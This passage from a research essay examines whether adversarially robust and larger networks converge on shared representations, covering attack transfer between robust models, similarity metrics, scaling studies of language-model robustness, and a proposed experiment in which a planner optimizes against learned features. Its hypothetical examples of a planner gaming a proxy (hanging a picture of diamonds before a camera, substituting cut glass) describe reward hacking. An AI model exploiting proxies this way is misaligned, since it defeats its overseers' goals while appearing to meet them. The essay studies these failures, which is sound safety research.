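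The parts can also be different views of the animal, such as a second photograph from another camera, a drawing, or a recording of its bark. The class is redundant across all of these. A pattern that comes from how one dataset was collected and compressed would be absent from the drawing and perhaps from the second photograph, so it would fail redundancy. Fine detail that belongs to real fur might appear in a photograph from another camera but not in a pencil drawing. Fragile features seem most likely to fail redundancy across views like these. The weak results that Li and colleagues got from self-supervised learners point the same way, although their experiment varied the learners and kept the photographs the same.

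So a strict reading of the theory excludes many fragile features, if an engineer chooses varied enough parts. It doesn't exclude a classifier that has the right concept but detects it from the tint. The attack breaks redundancy, because afterwards the tint indicates a cat while the ears, the second photograph and the bark all still indicate a dog. An engineer could detect that disagreement if the readout used all those sources. An ordinary classifier gets only one photograph, and nothing in its training penalizes it for relying on whichever signal is easiest to use.

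## Image classifiers trained to resist attack

Attacking a classifier while it trains can discourage it from relying on fragile signals. Networks trained this way have features that people recognize more easily, and some evidence suggests that different designs also become more alike. This is the most favourable evidence for a link between natural concepts and resistance to optimization, but either could cause the other.

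### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, search for the small change that most increases the network's error, and apply it.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives the changed photographs their original, correct labels.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

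where x is a photograph, y is its label, L is the network's error, and Δ is the set of changes that the engineer allows. For example, Δ might allow every pixel value to change by up to 4 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary training minimizes the same average without the change δ.

The invented picture with the faintly tinted pixels shows why this works. If Δ allows the attacker to reverse the tint, a network that relies on the tint gets nearly every training example wrong. Training therefore moves its weights towards signals that survive the attack, such as ears.

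The resistance is only partial, and the training lowers accuracy somewhat. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained a standard network design called ResNet-50 to withstand changes of 2 steps per pixel. It classified 61% of unaltered photographs correctly, 31% under a direct attack of that size, and 8% when the attacker could change each pixel by 5 steps. A "robust" network therefore resists attack better than an ordinary one, but only for changes similar to those in its training.

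### Features that people can recognize

People usually see the same thing in a photograph when its pixels change slightly. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that a network trained to be equally stable should use features closer to the ones people use. They compared ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 in two experiments.

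In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph until its activations in the layer just before the network's output nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. With the ordinary network, the altered picture still looked almost identical to the original. With the robust network, it came to resemble the other photograph. The method also worked for pictures from classes the network had not been trained on.

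The other experiment is closer to what a planner does with a learned concept. Engstrom and colleagues altered images to maximize a single activation, starting from photographs or random noise. With the ordinary network, this usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people. With the robust network, it produced recognizable features, and the same activation produced the same feature from different starting points. That feature also appeared in the test photographs where the activation was highest.

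This directly tests strong optimization against learned features, and the robust network's features held up much better. However, the evidence is mostly how the pictures look. A picture that people recognize as a diamond is a success only if the goal is a picture. A planner that is supposed to fill a vault with diamonds could instead print the picture and hang it in front of the camera. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the changes in Δ, which are small changes to each pixel, and swapping a diamond for cut glass is not one of them.

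Engstrom and colleagues also built human perception into the experiment by choosing a Δ made up of changes that people ignore and training on those. The result therefore doesn't show that networks find human-like features on their own.

### Different designs, similar networks

In 2022, Jones, Springer and colleagues, in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, reported that robustness also makes networks of different designs more alike. They started from a standard similarity score called linear CKA. To compute it, a researcher runs the same images through two networks and records each network's activations in a table, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's average, the score for tables A and B is

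CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator measures how strongly the neurons of one network vary together with those of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating the activations of either network leaves the score unchanged.

In *a better index of similarity*, a blog post on the work, Jones explains how this score can mislead. Suppose one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so the two detectors fire together and the score is high, even though the networks rely on different features.

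To separate such features, the researchers altered images in much the same way as Engstrom and colleagues. They started from a picture of another class, such as a toucan, and altered it until the tail network's activations matched those for a cat. The result is a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears, so the ear network doesn't respond to it. They then computed CKA on these "inverted" images.

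Across nine designs trained on ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. Making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other design, however robust the other network was. The researchers concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

Other measures gave similar results. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a variant of CKA and found that networks of different designs were more similar when adversarial training used larger changes to the images. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, measured how far two networks ignore the same changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks scored high even when their designs differed. But two networks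 of the same design had less in common when they were trained for robustness by different methods, so a network can become robust in more than one way.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the measure that compares each image's nearest neighbours showed a clear trend for ordinary photographs. For inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

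They also found that the networks agreed less often on ordinary photographs as robustness increased, whereas nearly interchangeable networks should classify the same photograph in the same way. Robust networks are less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement, but agreement was also far below the maximum that the differences in accuracy allowed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into an answer. When they trained a new final layer on the existing features of the most robust ImageNet networks, agreement rose above that of ordinary networks, except in pairs that included one weak design. So on ImageNet, robust training made the networks' features more alike, but not their final layers.

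### Which way the link runs

Robustness could make networks more alike even if similarity does nothing to make them robust. Suppose 1,000 features are useful for classifying photographs, 100 of them robust and 900 fragile, and each network uses 50. Ordinary networks draw theirs at random from all 1,000, while adversarial training restricts a network to the robust 100.

| | Features two networks share, on average | Robust features among those shared | Robust features among all those a network uses |
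|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Two robust networks | 25 | 100% | 100% |

Two adversarially trained networks share ten times as many features as two ordinary networks, because adversarial training leaves them fewer features to choose from. But in both pairs, a shared feature is no more likely to be robust than any other. If an engineer kept only the features that two ordinary networks share, 90% of them would still be fragile.

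If the two pairs are pooled, sharing and robustness are correlated only because adversarial training causes both. About 92% of the shared features would be robust, compared with 55% of all features in use, so an engineer could easily be misled into treating sharing as a good sign of robustness. Selecting features for being shared, or training ordinary networks to agree, would then be a case of causal Goodhart.

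Different networks can learn the same features without those features being robust. In the experiments with mislabelled photographs, five ordinary network designs learned the same fragile pattern. Real networks don't learn features at random, however, and sharing would be evidence of robustness if networks shared features because ordinary training favoured robust ones.

These studies varied robustness and measured similarity. Klabunde and colleagues came closest to testing the reverse when they trained a new final layer. The networks' answers became more alike, and the networks lost some of their robustness. This doesn't settle the matter, because the new layer was trained on ordinary photographs, which would probably reduce robustness anyway. A proper test would make networks more alike without training them against attacks, then measure how well they resist attack.

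### Attacks that pass between robust networks

If robust networks share more features, they may also share more of the errors that remain. Awad and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They built attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 photographs. The table shows the average share of altered photographs that the larger networks still classified correctly, so a lower figure means the attack transferred better.

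| Attack built on | Accuracy of robust networks | Accuracy of ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust networks withstood attacks built on ordinary networks fairly well, but attacks built on other robust networks did them the most damage. This pattern held both within and between the two main families of image network, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

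To explain this, Awad and colleagues looked at which parts of a photograph most influenced each network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that an attack on a robust network works on many other networks because it disrupts general visual concepts that those networks also use. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the overlap between the two kinds of network is asymmetric. However, Awad and colleagues base their explanation on a few example pictures.

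*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found a similar effect with smaller changes, at most 4 steps per pixel. One of the strongest transfer attacks fooled an ordinary network 87% of the time but a robust one only 2%. Building the attack on a robust network raised the success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the attacks and robust targets tested.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured the shared weakness more directly. They made sensitivity maps of ordinary and robust versions of four network designs, using 100 photographs. Each map marks a pixel value +1 if raising it would noticeably increase the network's error, −1 if lowering it would, and 0 if changing it would have little effect. They compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity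 was near zero between ordinary networks and between ordinary and robust ones, but consistently positive between robust networks, even across designs.

They then used a basic attack, with nothing added to help it transfer, and limited it to 4 steps per pixel. For classifiers, the table gives the share of 500 photographs that fooled a network. The last row comes from a system that answers questions about pictures. Only its image encoder, the part that processes the picture, varied.

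| Networks | Attack built on the network itself | Attack built on another network in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers, attack built on ResNet-50 | 100% | 2.8% |
| Four robust classifiers | 30% | 5.8% |
| Three robust image encoders | 13% | 8.2% |

Robust classifiers made far fewer errors than ordinary networks under direct attack, but transferred attacks succeeded about a fifth as often as direct ones, compared with about a thirty-fifth as often for the ordinary networks. For the encoders, transferred attacks succeeded about three-fifths as often. All three encoders were retrained from the same ordinary encoder, CLIP, so they might have inherited their weaknesses from it. But attacks built on CLIP worked on them at most 0.6% of the time, which suggests that robust training created much of their shared weakness.

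Wang and colleagues found the same problem in defences that clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. A basic attack that ignored the cleaning step succeeded 16% of the time on average against eight cleaning methods. An attack built against a ninth method succeeded against those eight 58% to 96% of the time. All the systems used the same classifier, which helps the attack, but attacks built against simple blurring mostly failed against the strongest cleaning methods, so the shared classifier can't be the whole explanation.

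### What a second robust network can catch

A second network is less useful as a check when both networks are robust, because a larger share of the first network's errors will also fool the second. The reward models that all favoured lists had the same problem. Klabunde and colleagues also found that robust networks disagree more often on ordinary photographs. An alarm that goes off whenever two robust networks disagree would therefore go off more often when nobody is attacking them, and would miss a larger share of the attacks that fool one of them.

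The 2.8% describes an attacker who targets one network and ignores the other, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks make a safer pair. When Wang and colleagues used an attack designed to transfer, it fooled the other ordinary networks 14.3% of the time, while its success between robust networks stayed at 5.9%. A planner that must pass both networks has a reason to attack both, and since a direct attack on an ordinary network almost always works, a joint attack on two of them probably would too. A joint attack on two robust networks would work far less often, because it can't succeed more often than the best direct attack on either one.

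The figures also overstate how many attacks would get past the pair, because Wang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. Two fooled networks may give different wrong answers, and the engineer would notice the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers seek "vulnerability diversity", meaning defences whose remaining weaknesses differ. This partly conflicts with the hope for natural abstractions, under which similarity between networks would be a good sign. An engineer might resolve the conflict by looking for networks that share features but have different readouts, although none of these studies tests whether such networks would have different weaknesses.

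### When the picture itself has changed

Defenders of robust features can reply that some of these shared errors aren't errors. If an attacker can fool a robust network only by changing what a picture shows, then other networks and people should change their answers too. Experiments by Engstrom and colleagues show that this happens when the changes are unlimited. If a photograph of a dog is altered until it resembles a cat, it should get the label "cat", and several networks giving that answer would be a success for the concept.

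*Defense That Attacks* doesn't answer this reply well. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to withstand changes of 2 steps per pixel but built the transferred attacks with changes of up to 16 steps. Changes of that size are often visible, and the team's own explanation is that the attack disrupts the parts that make an ostrich look like an ostrich. They measured the networks' answers but not people's, so their figures can't show whether the networks were fooled or the pictures had stopped looking like their subjects.

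Wang and colleagues argue that large changes can damage a picture enough to lower the accuracy of many networks that have no weakness in common. At 16 steps, a basic attack built on a robust network fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. At 4 steps, a similar attack built on a different robust network fooled an ordinary one only 5.6% of the time. They therefore base their main results on changes of 4 steps. They also count only photographs that every network in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, so that existing mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

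With these controls, the remaining transfer is much less likely to come from changes to what the picture shows, but it still could. *RobustBlack* defines the allowed changes as those that keep the true label, and researchers usually assume that 4 steps meets this condition without asking people. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so an attack can succeed by turning one kind of terrier into another. A tiny change to an already ambiguous photograph might change a careful person's judgement too, and some of the 5.8% may be such cases.

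The sensitivity maps are harder to explain this way, because they describe how networks respond to unaltered photographs. But we would also expect aligned maps if robust networks all relied on the right parts of the animal. Asking people to label the altered photographs that fooled several robust networks would separate shared mistakes from pictures that had really changed.

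## Larger models whose representations grow alike

Adversarial training makes image networks more alike, but an engineer has to choose the attacks and run the extra training. Some researchers think models also come to represent the world more similarly simply as they get larger and better, whatever data they learned from. If this convergence also made concepts robust, larger models would be harder to fool even without adversarial training.

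### Neighbours in pictures and captions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, training data are the shadows. The idea resembles the universality hypothesis about natural abstractions, but it concerns whole representations rather than single concepts.

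To compare a model that reads pictures with one that reads text, the researchers used photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. The two models' activations have different lengths and no common coordinates, so they compared neighbours:

1. For each photograph, find the ten other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly.
2. For its caption, find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
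3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by ten.

Averaged over n pairs, with k neighbours on each list, this gives the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

score = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if the lists always match. Two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours (k) among 1,024 pairs (n).

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the nearest neighbours in its representations matched those in vision models. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining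 gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and large networks lean more strongly towards simple solutions. A preference for simplicity doesn't favour robust features, though. Summary length is a simple feature, and five separately trained reward models all relied on it too heavily. Some of the convergence may also come from developers copying one another's methods and designing for the same hardware.

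Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealized world in which every kind of data records each event without loss. There, certain learners all end up with the same similarity between two observations a and b, apart from a constant:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. Real data do lose information. A caption can't convey what a total eclipse is like, and a photograph can't easily express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the information that two signals share to limit how far models can align. This limit resembles the redundancy condition, since a natural latent also contains only what each part of the world reveals.

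### How much of the similarity is luck

Larger models can look more alike by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the models' width and depth.

Wider models can score higher on linear CKA, which measures how strongly the neurons of two networks vary together, because with many neurons and few examples even unrelated activations seem to vary together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. Two unrelated models whose activations each vary in about 100 effective directions score about 0.10 on 1,024 pairs, and with 400 directions each they score 0.39. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by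 luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that photographs get the wrong ones. They repeat the whole calculation on the shuffled pairs many times, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the real score, and it is zero if s is below c.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which, and that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

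In October 2026 Shi and colleagues objected that the calibration itself can remove a trend. Suppose a small language model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger model appears less similar. The threshold depends on the pair of layers that would match best by chance, which may not be the pair that gave the real score. The table shows how consistently linear CKA with vision models rose with size in four families of language models, from 1 (always rose) to −1 (always fell).

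| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth, either halfway through the models or at the end, calibration never changed the direction of the trend. They conclude that it remains an open question whether overall geometry converges.

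Their own results are also fragile. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They expected that calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it came out at −0.88. Preprocessing can also change the results, even for the neighbour trend, which survives calibration. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours when they clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. When they only rescaled the activations, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92.

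### Sharing neighbours, links or distances

Two models can give items the same neighbours but place them different distances apart. Suppose three networks each place five photographs along a line.

| Network | Tabby | Siamese cat | Husky | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

All three have the same nearest neighbours. The cats are closest to each other, as are the husky and the wolf, and the truck is closest to the wolf.

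Networks A and B also share larger-scale relations. The shortest set of links that joins all five photographs is the same in both, and it includes a link from the Siamese cat to the husky. In network C, that link runs from the tabby to the husky instead, so A and C share only three of the four links.

No two of the networks have exactly the same geometry. In network A, the truck is seven times as far from the wolf as the husky is, but in network B it is only three times as far.

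*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to reinterpret the earlier result. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local score based on which items are near each other with global scores based on numerical similarities, so the scores differed both in scale and in the kind of information they used. The paper added a global score based only on relations, which is the share of links that two models have in common when each joins all 1,024 items by the shortest route. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size, as the local score did.

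They then required distances to match as well, giving each shared link the weight

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / t)

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller t is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight when t is 1, 39% when t is 0.1 and almost nothing when t is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| Strictness (t) | Neighbours | Shortest links |
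|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Very roughly, we would see this if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20%. That may be a large difference, because distances between points in a space with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. Agreement also grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. This is stronger evidence against convergence in distances than the lower scores are, because a stricter test lowers every score.

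The evidence for large-scale relations is weaker than it looks. In network A, three of the four links join a photograph to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues prove that the shortest set of links always contains every such link. In their data, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in over 90% of model pairs, but they could not establish that the match improved with model size.

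### Coarse categories and fine detail

Neighbour scores also depend on the size of the collection. With 1,024 Wikipedia photographs, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 photographs. In a large collection, a vision model can match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to that of a different car of the same make, which lowers the score even though both matches are sensible.

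Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the ten nearest. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organize the detail within them differently. Better language models and richer captions didn't close the gap.

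Shi and colleagues reply that as a collection grows, a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region, so scores fall partly because the test becomes finer. In their runs, each doubling of the collection cut the agreement between vision and language models by about a third and the agreement between different vision models by about a seventh. Two copies of a Pythia language model trained from different random initializations showed almost no decline. The two teams disagree more about what counts as convergence than about the facts. For natural abstractions, these results suggest that different learners can easily share the concept "car", but that the boundaries a planner might exploit, such as the one between a diamond and a very good imitation, may depend on the learner.

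### What an exploit would depend on

All of these scores compare ordinary pictures and captions, so their bearing on exploits is a matter of inference.

Suppose an attacker alters the photograph of the truck until network A places it at 0.5, between the two cats. A readout that labels a photograph by its nearest neighbours then labels it "cat". If network B shares A's neighbours for every possible picture, including altered ones, it also places the altered truck among the cats and makes the same mistake, even if its exact distances differ from A's. But agreement on 1,024 ordinary pictures does not determine where B places an altered one, and B may leave the truck at 9.

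Distances matter when the goal can be met to different degrees. For example, a planner might be rewarded for moving pictures as far as possible from the cats. Turning the wolf into the truck gains 14 points in network A and 3 in network B. If the change carries a 5-point penalty, only a planner that uses network A will make it.

If the distance between any two possible pictures is exactly the same in two networks, their representations differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. Any exploit of one network then works on the other once someone converts the readout to match. Attacks transferred in a similar way between the small networks whose feature directions had the same arrangement.

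In each case, shared representations determine whether an error carries over to a second network, not whether the first network makes it. An attack succeeds because a tiny change in the pixels causes a large change in the activations. A similarity score doesn't compare pixels with activations, so two networks can match perfectly and both be easy to fool.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that strong networks agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the exact distances between them. In its statistical model, each object has a short list of attributes, such as "furry" and "has whiskers", and every network represents the object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise. All networks share the same list, but their weights, directions and noise differ. Neighbours tend to match because they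 have many attributes in common, while exact distances also depend on the parts that differ. As the model predicts, the attributes that Bangachev and colleagues extracted from networks often matched better across networks than the raw activations did.

The noise should be greatest for things that are rare in training. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and their results fit an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. A word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. A strong search moves towards rare cases, so it would tend to leave the region where the models agree. A second model is more useful as a check on these cases, provided that the two models' noise is independent, but this gives no reason to trust either model on them.

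On this account, size could also help by reducing the overlap between features. Bangachev and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of attributes, the directions overlapped less in networks with more activations. If overlap between features causes some attacks, as the experiments on superposition suggest, then wider networks should be harder to fool, unless they use the extra room to store more features.

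### Do larger models resist attack better?

The most systematic evidence on language models comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested the Pythia family, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained most of the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Each attack added a short string to a text the model had classified correctly, and the researchers recorded how often the answer changed.

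Without training against attacks, size helped on some tasks and not on others:

- On film reviews, an attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.
- On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

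Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this. Even the smallest Pythia model sorted at least 98% of the emails correctly.

Size did help consistently in the test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, because larger models learned more from each example of an attack. Larger models also coped better with kinds of attack missing from their training, though training them took more computation for the same gain. So size seems to make robustness training more effective, but does not seem to remove the need for it.

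Attackers still had the advantage. When both sides doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

Reward models matter more directly for Goodhart's law, because engineers use them as proxies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 26 million pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and, as far as the researchers knew, never against attacks. Attacks that insert sentences into a text succeeded more often as size increased, though the middle model was generally the hardest to fool. Three models are few, but they come from one family and share training data, so size is a likelier explanation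 of the differences.

For image classifiers that do train against attacks, size brings steady but slow gains. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Their best network classified 74% of attacked test images correctly, 3 points more than the previous record, although the best classifiers get almost every unaltered image right. They fitted the remaining error with the formula

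L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the error that remains however large both become. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level by size alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about a billion times the computation behind their best network.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would also be about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. This helps answer the earlier question of whether robust networks are fooled or the pictures have changed. If about 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error come from changed pictures, the remaining 16 are real mistakes. This split is rough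 because the study was small and the images are tiny.

### Pythia in both sets of experiments

Studies of convergence and studies of attacks mostly use different models and address different questions. Similarity scores average over ordinary inputs, while attacks search for the worst case near each input. Jones and Klabunde and their colleagues measured both on the same image classifiers and found that similarity tended to rise with robustness, but they varied adversarial training, not model size.

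The Pythia models allow a rough comparison across sizes. Their similarity to vision models increased with size even after the disputed calibration. But the larger Pythia model was easier to attack on spam, and both models in that comparison fall within the range of sizes that Shi and colleagues studied. On film reviews, larger models were much more robust. So robustness did not reliably increase with convergence.

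This comparison is imperfect because Howe and colleagues retrained each model as a classifier, while Shi and colleagues measured the models as released. A language model's similarity to vision models on captioned photographs may also have little to do with how it processes email.

Huh and colleagues suggest that, if the training data are varied enough, larger models should make up fewer false statements and exaggerate the biases in their data less. They add that the models would then reflect those biases more accurately, and they don't claim that convergence would stop attacks. For a reward model trained on raters who slightly prefer long summaries, convergence would mean learning that preference faithfully, and a search could still exploit it.

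### Doubts about a shared reality

Koepke and colleagues doubt that there is one reality for models to converge on. They draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes. On this view, the worlds of vision and language models overlap in the coarse categories they share.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, question what similarity scores can show about any reality, shared or not. Their main argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state is active whenever an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and be mistaken about the horse, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and make no mistake. The activity is the same either way, so it can't settle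 what the state represents. Even if two networks agreed on every photograph, including the badly lit horse, their perfect similarity score would not show what their states represent.

Landau and Keren favour theories that tie the content of a state to its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Some of these theories rely on evolution, which would exclude AI models, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that learning from feedback can supply the function. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the parts of a model use a representation in particular tasks, instead of only measuring how similar it is to another model's.

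Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it needs no theory of content. Landau and Keren themselves describe a more modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. Huh and colleagues also allow that the "reality" in question could be just the pattern of which observations occur together. On that reading, the hypothesis holds if different models come to make the same predictions.

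The reply seems right as a defence of a claim about learners, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to use a shared concept as a goal. A model can predict photographs well with a state that covers both dogs and badly lit horses, as long as other parts of the model keep track of the light. If the engineer rewards a planner whenever that state is active, the planner can earn the reward with dogs or by dimming the lights in a stable.

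## An experiment comparing shared and model-specific features

The studies of robust classifiers made networks robust and then measured how similar they were. A direct test of natural abstractions would instead select some features because many learners share them and others because only one learner has them, use a search to optimize hard for each kind, and measure what happens to the target. The design below does this with a planner that arranges objects in a simulated room. Several published experiments have already tried parts of it.

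### A room with a complete inventory

The experimenter needs a target she can compute for any case the search reaches, however strange. People's labels may be unreliable on strange cases, and a gold reward model can share the proxy's mistakes. A renderer, a program that turns a written description of a scene into pictures, avoids both problems. Here the description lists every lamp and every object on a table, with its material, size and position, and four simulated cameras photograph the table. The target is the total weight of diamond in the scene, which the program adds up from the list.

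The planner edits the description within a fixed budget. Diamonds use a lot of the budget, while cut glass and coloured lamps use little. The proxy is a feature that some network computes from the four pictures.

Stevinson and colleagues could compute the right answer for their toy networks' inputs, so they didn't need people to judge whether an attack had changed it, as they might have with images. They recomputed the right answer after every attack and counted the attack as a success only if it had changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

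A computable target can still leave out part of what the experimenter wants. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot learns to open a drawer but may open a distractor instead or as well. The paper counts a "wrong-object failure" only when the robot fails at the task. That count misses runs in which the robot does the task and also opens the distractor, so the paper also reports how often the robot opened the distractor. The experimenter with the diamonds should likewise decide before the search what else to record, such as diamonds that no camera can see.

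### Sixty networks

The networks should differ in more than their random seed, because networks trained on the same data can pick up the same flaws from it. Three network designs, two training methods (learning from labels or filling in hidden patches of a picture), two collections of training scenes and five seeds give 60 networks. Each network has four others that differ from it only in seed, and ten that differ in design, training method and training scenes. Checking whether a feature recurs in those ten is a stricter test than checking the four.

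It would help to plant a flaw in one collection of training scenes, for example by usually placing diamonds under a bluish lamp. Networks trained on that collection will probably learn to treat bluish light as a sign of diamonds, whatever their random seed, and networks trained on the other collection won't. The experimenter then has at least one feature that she knows is both shared and exploitable, and she can check that her search exploits it.

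### Features from sparse autoencoders

A network's individual activations usually mix several features, so the experimenter has to separate them first. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ W z + b

The list z gives the strength of each feature, and its entries are almost all zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close to the originals as possible while limiting how many features can be active at once.

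Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. They matched the features in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if two similarity measures matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. The shared fraction was 42% for autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

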